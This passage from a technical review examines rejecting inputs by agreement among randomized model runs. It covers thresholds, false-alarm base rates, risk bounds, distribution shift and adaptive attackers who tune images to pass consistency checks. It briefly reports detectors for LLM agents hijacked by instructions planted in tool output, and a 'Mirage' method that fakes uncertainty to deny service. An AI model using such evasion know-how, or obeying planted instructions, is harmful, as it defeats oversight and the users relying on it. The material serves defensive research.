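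One response is therefore to fix the random seed, so that the same ten masks are used for every input. About 17% of attacked pictures with a true vote share of 0.6 would still pass, but resubmitting a rejected picture would give the same result. An attacker could still change a few pixels and hope for different votes, and one who learned the seed could design a picture for those ten masks. Lucas and colleagues found that knowing the seed made almost no difference against randomized smoothing with at least five noisy copies. However, a known seed invalidates the method's mathematical guarantee. Fixing the noise did more harm to a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. With one fixed noise pattern, this defence withstood attacks on 67% of images instead of 88%. Alternating between three patterns recovered the difference.

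Another defense is to limit the number of tries. Allowing two tries instead of five cuts the attacker's chance of success from 60% to 31%. But a limit per account does little against someone with many accounts, and it also affects honest users, who benefit from retrying. The ordinary photograph above fails on a single try 7% of the time, but fails twice in a row only 0.5% of the time.

The third option is to use more runs:

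| Rule | Accepts true share 0.9 | Accepts true share 0.6 | Accepts true share 0.6 at least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 17% | 60% |
| 16 of 20 | 96% | 5% | 23% |
| 80 of 100 | 99.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Using a hundred runs instead of ten nearly removes the problem but takes ten times the computation. The extra runs don't help against an attack that raises the true vote share for the wrong label to 0.8 or more, because the attacked picture still passes more than half the time under all three rules.

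### Most rejections are false alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the system rejects 90% of attacks and 5% of clean inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would reject 90 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 1.8% of the rejected inputs (90 of 5,085) would be attacks.

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and r the false rejection rate, the share of rejections that are attacks is

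πd / (πd + (1 − π)r).

Precision is the share of rejections that are attacks. In the example, the false rejection rate would have to fall to 0.09% for precision to reach 50%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change precision.

In a 2000 paper, Axelsson argued that intrusion detection needs a very low false alarm rate. Erbacher (2022) revisits that argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. He reports that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on the order of once per hundred harmless events, and only rare exceptions reached one per thousand.

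Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined how the attack rate affects precision for a newer kind of attack. A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail program, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1% it would be 0.004. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless session. At a 2% attack rate, it was 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but 0.039 if all of them were chosen to resemble attacks.

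If a rejection only sends the picture to a person, the 4,995 false rejections just take up some working time. But if the system accuses the user of an attack each time it rejects a picture, 98% of those accusations are wrong.

The best threshold also depends on how common attacks are. Yun and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10 against the fast gradient sign method, with an attacker who did not account for the detector. They counted a clean image as a success if the system accepted it and labelled it correctly, and an attacked image as a success if the system rejected it or labelled it correctly.

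| False rejection rate | Success on clean images | Success on attacked images | Overall, 1% attacks | Overall, 50% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 91.6% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 84.7% | 90.9% |

The 5% threshold catches many more attacks than the 1% threshold, but it gives better overall results only if more than about 14% of inputs are attacks. This holds if rejecting a legitimate input is as bad as letting an attack succeed. An operator who considers a successful attack a hundred times worse should accept a higher false rejection rate.

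### A good AUROC can hide a useless threshold

The AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, including those that reject half of all clean inputs, which few operators could use. If an operator can tolerate a false rejection rate of at most 5%, only the first twentieth of the curve matters, and it contributes at most 0.05 to the total. A detector that caught no attacks until the false rejection rate reached 5%, and every attack after that, would still have an AUROC of 0.95.

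Real detectors have milder versions of this problem. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their own detector with full knowledge of its rule. On CIFAR-10, under an attack that takes many small gradient steps, the detector's AUROC was 0.79. It detected 39% of the successful attacks at a false rejection rate of 5%, and 22% at 1%. On photographs of house numbers, under a different attack, the AUROC was 0.72, but the detection rate was only 2.4% at a 5% false rejection rate, so the detector rejected clean images about twice as often as attacked ones.

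*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision together with the detection rate, and computing the area under the curve only up to a false alarm rate that people can handle. It also warns that precision is misleading if attacks are more common in the test set than in real use, a warning that also applies here. A detection rate at a stated false rejection rate avoids this problem because readers can use both rates to calculate precision for their own attack rate.

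### Choosing a threshold by cost or by error rate

An operator worried about ordinary mistakes may prefer to base the threshold on the cost of an error. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans* (2021) gives the best rule as abstaining when the most likely class has probability at most 1 − c. For example, if asking a person costs a twentieth as much as a mistake, the system should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

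*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models that work through a problem step by step. The system estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct and stops as soon as this falls below the value assigned to the fallback.

The cost rule requires the true probability that a prediction is correct, which a vote share doesn't provide. Predictions that win nine votes out of ten might be right 99% of the time or 70% of the time, depending on the model. The costs can also be hard to state, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. They let the operator specify the highest acceptable selective risk instead. Franc and Prusa show that minimizing cost, maximizing coverage under a limit on risk, and minimizing risk at a fixed coverage all lead to the same type of rule, so the choice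 between them depends mostly on which number the operator can specify.

Geifman and El-Yaniv call their method selection with guaranteed risk. It needs n labelled clean inputs that were not used in training, a target risk, and a small number δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. It works as follows:

1. Sort the inputs by score and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the inputs that this threshold accepts, m, and the errors among them, e.
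3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, try a looser threshold. Otherwise try a stricter one.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

The bound in step 3 is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^{m−j} = δ′,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of m. The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. The search takes about log₂ n steps, and every step is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample. The method therefore divides δ by the number of steps to get δ′. With 5,000 inputs, there are 13 steps.

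When there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ′. For a single threshold fixed in advance and δ′ = 5%, b is roughly 3/m, a rule that *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) quotes from medical statistics. An operator therefore needs at least 300 accepted inputs with no errors to show that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the threshold this way in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, with a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001. The selected threshold accepted about 3,900 of 5,000 calibration images, with about 31 errors, and they report a bound of 0.99%. That bound looks too low. If the true error rate were 0.99%, about one sample in eight would have 31 or fewer errors, and solving the equation for δ′ = 0.001/13 gives a bound of about 1.5%. The threshold did meet its target on the separate test images,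 but the published counts don't support 99.9% confidence in the reported bound.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies this method to identifying molecules from mass spectra, and *COIN* (2025) uses the same kind of bound to decide which generated answers to keep.

If the score is a vote share, the strictest possible threshold is unanimity. If 2% of the model's unanimous answers are wrong, no threshold can reach a target error rate of 1%, and extra labelled data won't help. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* similarly argues that agreement among several models has to be calibrated against correctness before it can limit risk.

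### What happens when the inputs change

The conformal rule and the risk bound both assume that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs. Yun and colleagues set a threshold that rejects 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. They then added random noise to other images and kept only those whose label the noise did not change. The detector rejected between 4% and 5% of these harmless images when the noise was weak, but 17.5% when it was strong.

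In a second experiment they changed the images in five ways, and then recalibrated the threshold on clean images with the same change:

| Change | False rejection rate, old threshold | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Even without an attack, switching to a lower-resolution camera could make such a system almost useless by raising its false rejection rate. Recalibration restores the rate, but the operator must first notice the change and collect new images that are clean (unattacked). If attacked images made up 5% of the new calibration set and had the highest scores, the threshold would move above nearly every clean score, and similar attacks would mostly pass.

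A threshold can also become too lenient. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on four kinds of agent task and tested them on a fifth, using thresholds meant to catch 80% of attacks. One detector caught only 34.5% of the attacks on banking tasks. Another detector's false alarm rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%.

According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), if only the mix of inputs changes, giving more weight to the calibration inputs that resemble the new ones restores the guarantee of a risk bound. However, the operator has to know how the mix has changed, and coverage usually falls. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which fall outside the assistant's scope. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the precision of the accepted answers fell to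 0.753 with the old threshold. Exact reweighting raised it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

The problem is worse if the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. Comparing old and new inputs does not reveal the change, and a random model's runs will keep agreeing on the old answer. In the same study, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 after a 5% change of this kind but roughly halved coverage. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system abstained on everything. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time with 2,000 test requests.

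*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studied what happens when test data differs from training data, such as when a cancer detector is trained on images from one group of hospitals and tested on images from another. As the difference grew, selective classifiers got worse at ranking inputs from easy to hard and became "over-confidently wrong". An attacker causes the most extreme difference by choosing inputs to break the model, so a bound calculated on clean data gives no protection against attacks.

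### Who pays for a rejection

The threshold often burdens people other than the person who sets it. The operator pays reviewers, but a user whose picture the system rejects has to wait, or goes without the service if there is no fallback. Users with poor cameras would probably have more pictures rejected than others, since noise and pixelation strongly affected Yun and colleagues' detector.

Common ways of scoring defences can hide the harm of unnecessary rejections. In the comparison of thresholds above, the system got full credit for rejecting an attacked image even if it would have labelled the image correctly. By that measure, a system that rejects every altered image gets a perfect score on them. But many images that people send have been slightly altered by compression or a dusty lens, and rejecting the ones the model would label correctly makes the system less useful. *Stratified Adversarial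 Robustness with Rejection* (2023) criticises earlier work for not penalising the rejection of even infinitesimal changes, and proposes a loss function that penalises rejecting small changes more than large ones.

Some attackers want inputs to be rejected. A competitor might try to make a service unusable, or someone might want a particular person's documents to get stuck in a queue. With an agreement check, causing a rejection is no harder than causing a confident mistake. If a picture is changed gradually from one that every run labels "cat" to one that every run labels "dog", neither label can have much more than half of the votes at the point where "dog" overtakes "cat". An attacker who can cause a unanimous error within some limit on pixel changes can therefore stop partway and cause a rejection within the same limit. Many pictures can be pushed into the region of disagreement but not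 through it, so an attacker who can cause a rejection can't always cause a unanimous error.

If the system in the earlier example received 100,000 pictures a day, its reviewers would handle about 5,000 of them. An attacker who sent another 5,000 pictures designed to split the votes would double the reviewers' work. The operator could respond by loosening the threshold, but this would let more of the other attacks through.

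The party that trains the model can also abuse abstention. Rabanser describes a training method called Mirage, which adds artificial uncertainty for a chosen group of inputs. The model stays accurate, but that party can refuse to serve the group and present the refusals as caution. Rabanser proposes auditing whether the model's stated confidence matches its actual error rate, and using a cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use. Counting rejections wouldn't reveal the abuse, because a model that is genuinely uncertain about the same inputs would reject them too.

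## Does agreement say more than softmax confidence?

A classifier produces a softmax confidence on every run, so an operator can reject low-confidence inputs without extra computation. Repeating the run ten or fifty times makes sense only if agreement between runs separates right answers from wrong ones better than softmax confidence does.

How well a score works for rejecting inputs depends on the order in which it ranks them, not the size of its values. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* compares real systems with a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. The animal classifier described earlier labels 94% of clean photographs correctly, so with a perfect ranking it could answer 90% of them with no errors. Its actual selective risk at that coverage was 2%. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all the logits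 by one constant, does little to close such a gap between actual and perfect rankings because it makes the confidences more realistic but leaves their order almost unchanged. Agreement could close part of the gap, but only if it ranks some inputs better than softmax confidence does.

### Softmax confidence against dropout since 2017

In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv tested two ways of ranking images on VGG networks, a family of image classifiers: by softmax confidence, and by the variance, across dropout runs, of the output for the most probable class. They performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, softmax confidence was far better. At 60% coverage, 10% of the answers were wrong with softmax confidence, compared with more than 20% with dropout variance.

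Using variance as the score may have hurt dropout on ImageNet. If an output averages m across runs, its variance cannot exceed m(1 − m). An unsure network with a thousand classes might give its top class an average probability of only 0.1, which limits the variance to 0.09. An average of 0.5 allows a variance of up to 0.25, so the score can rank a very unsure prediction as safer than a moderately unsure one. Dropout was also applied only in the last fully connected layer, so the runs shared most of their computation.

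Five years later, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) reported a smaller loss on ImageNet with 30 dropout runs. The AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.868 to 0.850 for one VGG network and from 0.869 to 0.861 for MobileNetV3, a network small enough for phones. These drops are noticeable, since Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found values between 0.77 and 0.88 across 523 ImageNet classifiers. But the dropout comparison changed both the number of runs, from one to thirty, and the confidence measure, from the largest probability to the predictive entropy.

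In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested the two uses of repeated runs separately. They ran convolutional networks, the standard type of image network at the time, 50 times with dropout and ranked images by either averaged softmax confidence or mutual information. The table gives the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

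| Test images | Softmax confidence, one run | Averaged confidence, 50 runs | Mutual information, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals (iWildCam) | 6.23% | 5.26% | 5.35% |
| Objects (BREEDS) | 0.82% | 0.78% | 0.82% |
| Tissue slides (CAMELYON) | 1.01% | 0.69% | 0.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.02% | 6.70% | 7.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56% | 0.52% | 0.57% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.49% | 0.48% | 0.49% |

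Averaging beat the single run on all six collections. Mutual information did worse than averaging on all of them and clearly beat the single run only on the animals and the tissue slides. Some of averaging's advantage may come from more accurate predicted labels instead of better ranking, because this measure also falls when a model makes fewer mistakes.

Dropout runs can also make results worse. When a vision transformer (a newer type of network) was tested on tissue images that differed from its training images, the average selective risk was 6% for a single run and about 30% for both dropout scores.

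Rounding can also make softmax confidence less useful. A very confident network produces many values so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, and inputs with the same score can't be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found that switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised a vision transformer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.859 to 0.949. An operator should rule out this problem before running the model repeatedly on each input.

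Results outside ordinary photographs are similar. For text, *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) found that dropout and softmax confidence performed about equally, although dropout took at least ten times as much computation even when applied only to the final layer. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six collections of medical images in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, and none of the advanced scores consistently beat softmax confidence. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024). Softmax confidence from one network came close behind the top method, which averages the confidence of several networks. They did not test dropout.

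### A direct test with altered images

None of these comparisons explains why disagreement adds so little. Kalita and Singh addressed that question in October 2026 with a theoretical argument and 201 evaluations. They changed the image between runs and kept the weights fixed, and only one of their six changes, added noise, was random. Their score is therefore closely related to agreement among stochastic forward passes, but not identical to it.

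The changes are mild: a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, a slight blur, JPEG compression at quality 75, and noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the pixel range. Kalita and Singh used a vision-language model to check that the pictures still showed the same things, and it assigned the original class to all 360 altered images and all 60 unaltered ones. The classifiers were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed 22% of one group's labels, while extra brightness changed 3%.

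Their consistency score combines label stability, S, the counterpart of the vote share, with confidence deviation, D, the average change in the largest probability:

C = ½S + ½(1 − D).

The experiments used three collections of ordinary photographs and one of retinal scans, with 1,000 images per evaluation. Many of the networks were "frozen", meaning they kept weights learned from ImageNet and only a new final layer was trained on the task. Each combination of network and dataset was run with three random seeds. For networks already trained by others, the seed changed only the sample of images and the noise.

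### Why a changed label implies a small margin

The margin, γ, is the gap between the largest logit and the second largest. A change to the image moves every logit by some amount, and the displacement is the list of these movements. Its length, ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Kalita and Singh prove that the label can change only if

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

Suppose that the label changes from "cat" to "dog". The proof then has five steps:

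1. Before the change, the cat logit was above the dog logit by at least γ, because no other class was closer than the runner-up.
2. After the change, the dog logit is at least as large as the cat logit.
3. The dog logit must therefore have gained at least γ on the cat logit. If *a* is the size of the cat logit's movement and *b* the size of the dog logit's, then γ ≤ a + b.
4. For any two numbers, (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)². The last term only subtracts, so a + b ≤ √2 √(a² + b²).
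5. The displacement includes the movements of all the other classes too, so √(a² + b²) ≤ ‖Δ‖.

For example, suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 3, 1 and 0, so the margin is 2. Blurring changes them to 1.8, 2.1 and 0.1, and the label becomes "dog". The logits change by −1.2, 1.1 and 0.1. The length of this change is 1.63, and √2 times that is 2.31, which is more than the margin, as required. No constant smaller than √2 works, because if the cat logit falls by 1, the dog logit rises by 1 and the fox logit stays the same, √2 times the length of the change equals the margin.

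A large displacement does not necessarily change the label. The label stays the same if the displacement raises the cat logit or shifts all the logits by the same amount.

The proof holds regardless of what moves the logits, so it also applies to a dropout mask if the displacement is measured from the run without dropout. Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to certify that some labels will not flip, which a later section covers.

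### When agreement is redundant

A single run on the original image gives the margin. Stability and confidence deviation depend only on the original logits and the displacements, so any new information they provide comes from the displacements.

Consider two photographs with identical logits, one labelled correctly and one wrongly. Agreement can help to distinguish them only if wrong predictions tend to move differently from right ones. If displacement is unrelated to correctness among inputs with the same logits, then

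P(correct | logits, stability, deviation) = P(correct | logits).

No score that includes stability can then have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits alone.

The condition refers to the best possible use of the logits, which may not be softmax confidence. A consistency score could therefore still beat softmax confidence on a network whose probabilities rank its errors badly. But a better formula applied to the single run would then do at least as well, with far less computation.

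Kalita and Singh tested the condition on the 84 evaluations of frozen networks. They sorted the images into ten groups by margin and measured how well the size of the displacement separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, hardly better than chance. Label stability reached 0.535. Adding both measures to a statistical model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

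This test is slightly weaker than the theory requires, because images with the same margin can still differ in their other logits. It also doesn't test dropout directly. A mask that removes units might disturb wrong predictions more than right ones even if a slight rotation does not, and checking this would require repeating the experiment with masks.

### Results on clean images

The theory predicts that consistency should be no better than softmax confidence at finding errors on clean images. In practice it was worse. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions:

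| Networks (number of evaluations) | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks (48) | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers (36) | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 (42) | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen varied networks (39) | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Frozen networks with five final layers (36) | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

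For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score trailed softmax confidence by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), even though the check takes 8 to 15 times as much computation. The consistency score beat softmax confidence in 6 of the 36 evaluations of transformers and 3 of the 42 evaluations of fully trained networks.

Label stability, the measure closest to a vote share, did worst, partly because six changes allow only seven possible values and most images get the highest one. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking in the AUROC, so a score with many ties stays near 0.5. Confident errors were the hardest to detect. Among predictions with a softmax confidence of at least 0.9, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

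Kalita and Singh tried several fixes. Rescaling the confidence deviation raised the AUROC for frozen convolutional networks from 0.819 to 0.833. Making all six changes stronger lowered the AUROC for fully trained networks from 0.903 at the mildest level to 0.755 at the strongest.

Extra runs did help when Kalita and Singh averaged them. They altered each image by mirroring it and shifting it by two pixels, then ranked the images by average confidence. On the fully trained networks, this gave an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for a single run. On the thirteen varied networks, averaging only matched the single run's 0.865, but agreement among the labels for the altered images reached just 0.742. Averaging can improve the estimate of each class's probability, which agreement only measures more noisily.

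*Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) reports another benefit of combining predictions on altered versions of an input. Its systems return a list of labels that includes the right one with a chosen probability, and combining predictions made these lists 14% shorter on average under distribution shift. The effect the paper identifies does not change the largest probability, though, so it only indirectly supports using averages to decide when to reject an input.

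### Errors that stay stable

The largest gap between consistency and accuracy appeared on the retinal scans. The frozen networks labelled only 57% to 66% of them correctly, but kept over 90% of their labels under the changes.

The gap between consistency and accuracy came partly from a difference in class proportions between the training and test images. Drusen, small deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of them, and its wrong answers were as stable as any others. Adjusting the logits for the true class proportions removed about 40% of the gap.

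Kalita and Singh then produced the same failure deliberately by removing 98% of the birds and cats from CIFAR-10's training images. The resulting network recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set but kept 82% of its labels for them under the six changes. A network trained on few cats learns to use that label rarely, so it will repeat another label for a cat even when the picture is rotated slightly.

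Dropout can also fail to flag errors that a model repeats. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a cough detector 20 times on each sound recording. Predictive entropy averaged 0.45 on wrong answers and 0.57 on right ones, so the wrong answers were less uncertain on average. Keeping only the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy from 78% to 60%. Most of the false alarms came from speech.

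The team got better results by measuring how far a recording's internal features lay from those of known coughs. This distance separated real coughs from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.86.

The study covers a single classifier, and predictive entropy combines disagreement between runs with uncertainty within each run. The team reports that softmax confidence became useful for rejection after temperature scaling, but temperature scaling cannot change the order of a two-class model's confidences. The improvement must have another source, such as the new cut-off for calling a sound a cough.

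### Noisy images are an exception

Agreement should add information when something has distorted the original logits. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of damage. Across all 19, the consistency score was still slightly worse than softmax confidence (0.828 against 0.835), but on the four kinds of noise it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

Noise made the networks overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. Blur was the most useful of the six changes. On noisy images, it alone gave an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label caused by the noise is likely to change, while one caused by the object is likely to stay. Blurring can therefore affect two noisy images with the same logits differently, which the redundancy condition rules out.

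An operator would have trouble exploiting this because the better score depends on the kind of damage. On blurred images, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin. Kalita and Singh also trained a combination of the scores, which gained 0.13 over confidence alone when trained on labelled examples of the same noise. The gain fell to 0.067 with training on other kinds of noise, and to 0.002 with training on damage other than noise.

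### Attacks that ignore the check, and unfamiliar images

An attack deliberately distorts the logits. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. A limit of 2/255 means that no pixel value may change by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker tried only to fool the classifier and did not account for the check.

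The AUROC now measures how well a score separates ordinary CIFAR-10 images from attacked or unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images, and CIFAR-100 images, which look much like them but belong to other classes. Embedding drift, in the last row, is how far the features in the network's second-to-last layer move under the same six changes.

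| Score | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would beat softmax confidence on attacked images, and it did in all 42 evaluations at every limit. The attack makes the network very confident in a wrong class, so a rule that rejects low confidence accepts attacked images more readily than clean ones. Embedding drift, which measures how far the features move even when the label stays the same, did better still.

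At 8/255, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0.023, which means that attacked images nearly always had higher confidence than clean ones. Rejecting images with suspiciously high confidence would therefore score 0.977, better than anything else in the table. This rule would be useless in practice, because it would also reject the clean images that the network classifies most reliably, and an attacker could evade it by stopping at a lower confidence. At 2/255 it would score only 0.63, well below the consistency score.

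Consistency detected unfamiliar images less well than softmax confidence in both tests, and label stability did much worse. A network can call a bicycle "horse" under all six small changes to the picture, because these changes do not test whether the picture resembles the training data. Surprisingly, a consistency score based only on added noise detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.910, slightly better than softmax confidence. The same score was almost useless against attacks, where its AUROC fell to 0.061 at 8/255.

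### Two out of three

Lee and Vijayan (2025), in *Two Out of Three (ToT)*, also look for agreement among different views of one image. Their method works as follows:

1. The classifier labels the whole image.
2. A second model finds the part of the image that matches the label's broad category, such as "dog" for a retriever. The classifier then labels three crops of that part, each with a slightly wider border.
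3. If any crop gets the original label, the system accepts that label.
4. Otherwise, the system makes a third prediction by comparing the classifier's internal features with those of training images. It answers if one of the two most likely classes matches an earlier label, and abstains if neither does.

Lee and Vijayan tested five networks on two subsets of ImageNet. The crops disagreed with the original label on about 6% of clean images, and accuracy on the remaining images rose. They then attacked the networks with a pixel limit of 0.03, just under 8/255. Without further processing, the crops often received the attacker's label as well. Blurring the crops helped, as it did with Kalita and Singh's noisy images. With a blur of about 1.5 pixels, the crops disagreed with the original label on more than 80% of attacked images. The same blur raised the disagreement rate on clean images above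 the 6% measured without it.

The third prediction lets the system recover some answers that a plain reject rule would send to a person. With a blur of 2 pixels, 60% to 90% of its final answers on attacked images were correct, depending on the network. But step 4 also counts a match with the original label, which on an attacked image may be the label the attacker chose.

Lee and Vijayan did not compare their method with softmax confidence, so their evidence on the main question is weaker than Kalita and Singh's. Lee and Vijayan's attacks also targeted only the classifier, not the crops or the third prediction.

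### An attacker who aims for stability

Kalita and Singh also tested an attacker who knows about the six changes. This attacker searches for an image that maximises

(error on the true label) − λ × (instability of the new label),

where instability is averaged over the six changes, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about passing the check. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so the attack treats it as if it left the image unchanged when computing gradients. The last two columns below give the AUROC for ranking wrong predictions above right ones among the attacked images alone.

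| Pixel limit | λ | Attacks that change the label | Consistency, clean against attacked | Consistency, errors | Softmax confidence, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

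With λ = 5, the attacked images were more stable than clean ones, and detection AUROC at 4/255 fell to 0.09. But only 6% of these attacks still changed the label, so the low AUROC mostly reflects altered images that did not fool the network. Accepting those images does little harm.

The middle setting is more worrying. With λ = 1 and a limit of 8/255, 86% of the attacks changed the label, while detection was only 0.67. An attacker could also try several values of λ on the same picture and keep whichever result passes the check.

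The consistency score did better at ranking errors. Among attacked images, its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.87, while the AUROC of softmax confidence never exceeded 0.50. This is somewhat encouraging for an operator who wants to avoid wrong answers and does not need to know whether someone tampered with the image. These figures don't show how many successful attacks would pass at a threshold that rejects, say, 5% of clean images.

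Kalita and Singh ran this attack on four networks, with one objective and 20 steps. They did not try stronger objectives, which might avoid the trade-off between fooling the network and staying stable, and they do not claim adversarial robustness. Dropout and Bayesian networks need their own adaptive tests, because an attacker must find an image that works across their random weights.

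## Is one randomised model as good as several separately trained ones?

A deep ensemble is a group of networks that a developer trains on the same data from different random starting weights. To classify a picture, the system runs each network once and averages or compares the outputs. Four networks give four answers, as four dropout passes do, but the developer has to train and store all four networks. In most recent benchmarks, ensembles are better than dropout at ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong and at detecting unfamiliar inputs. This advantage seems to come mostly from averaging the outputs, and much less from measuring how far the networks disagree.

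### Why passes through one network share its mistakes

Training lowers a network's loss, a measure of its error on the training data. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is a different set of weights. Training moves downhill to the bottom of a basin. The landscape has many basins, and a different random start usually leads to a different one. Dropout stays near one solution, as Li and Gal explained, so the networks its masks produce all lie in the basin where training ended.

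As a rough model, suppose that the error in a network's score for a picture is

error = d + s + m,

where d comes from the training data, s from the random start and m from the dropout mask. If the three parts are independent, averaging T passes through one network divides the variance of m by T but leaves d and s as they were. Averaging several networks also shrinks s. Disagreement has the same limits. Passes through one network differ only in m, so they can all agree on a score that is badly wrong because of s.

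Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, checked whether networks in the same basin make the same mistakes. To find out whether two networks share a basin, they measured whether the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of weights. "Wrong agreement", the share of cases in which two networks give the same wrong label, was higher within a basin than between basins. Similarly, *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis in which Durasov's group attributed dropout's weaker results to the high correlation between its predictions.

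Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, measured the difference in disagreement directly. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and computed the average mutual information for four dropout passes and for four networks:

| Test images | Four dropout passes | Four networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 with severe damage | 0.088 | 0.176 |
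| House numbers | 0.122 | 0.277 |

The separate networks disagreed 1.7 times as much as the dropout passes on familiar images and 2.3 times as much on house numbers. This fits the idea that training makes separate networks give similar predictions on inputs like the training examples, but allows their predictions to differ on other inputs.

### When separately trained networks agree on an error

Training more networks doesn't affect d. If the training set contains almost no cats, as in Kalita and Singh's experiment, training another network from a new random start doesn't add any.

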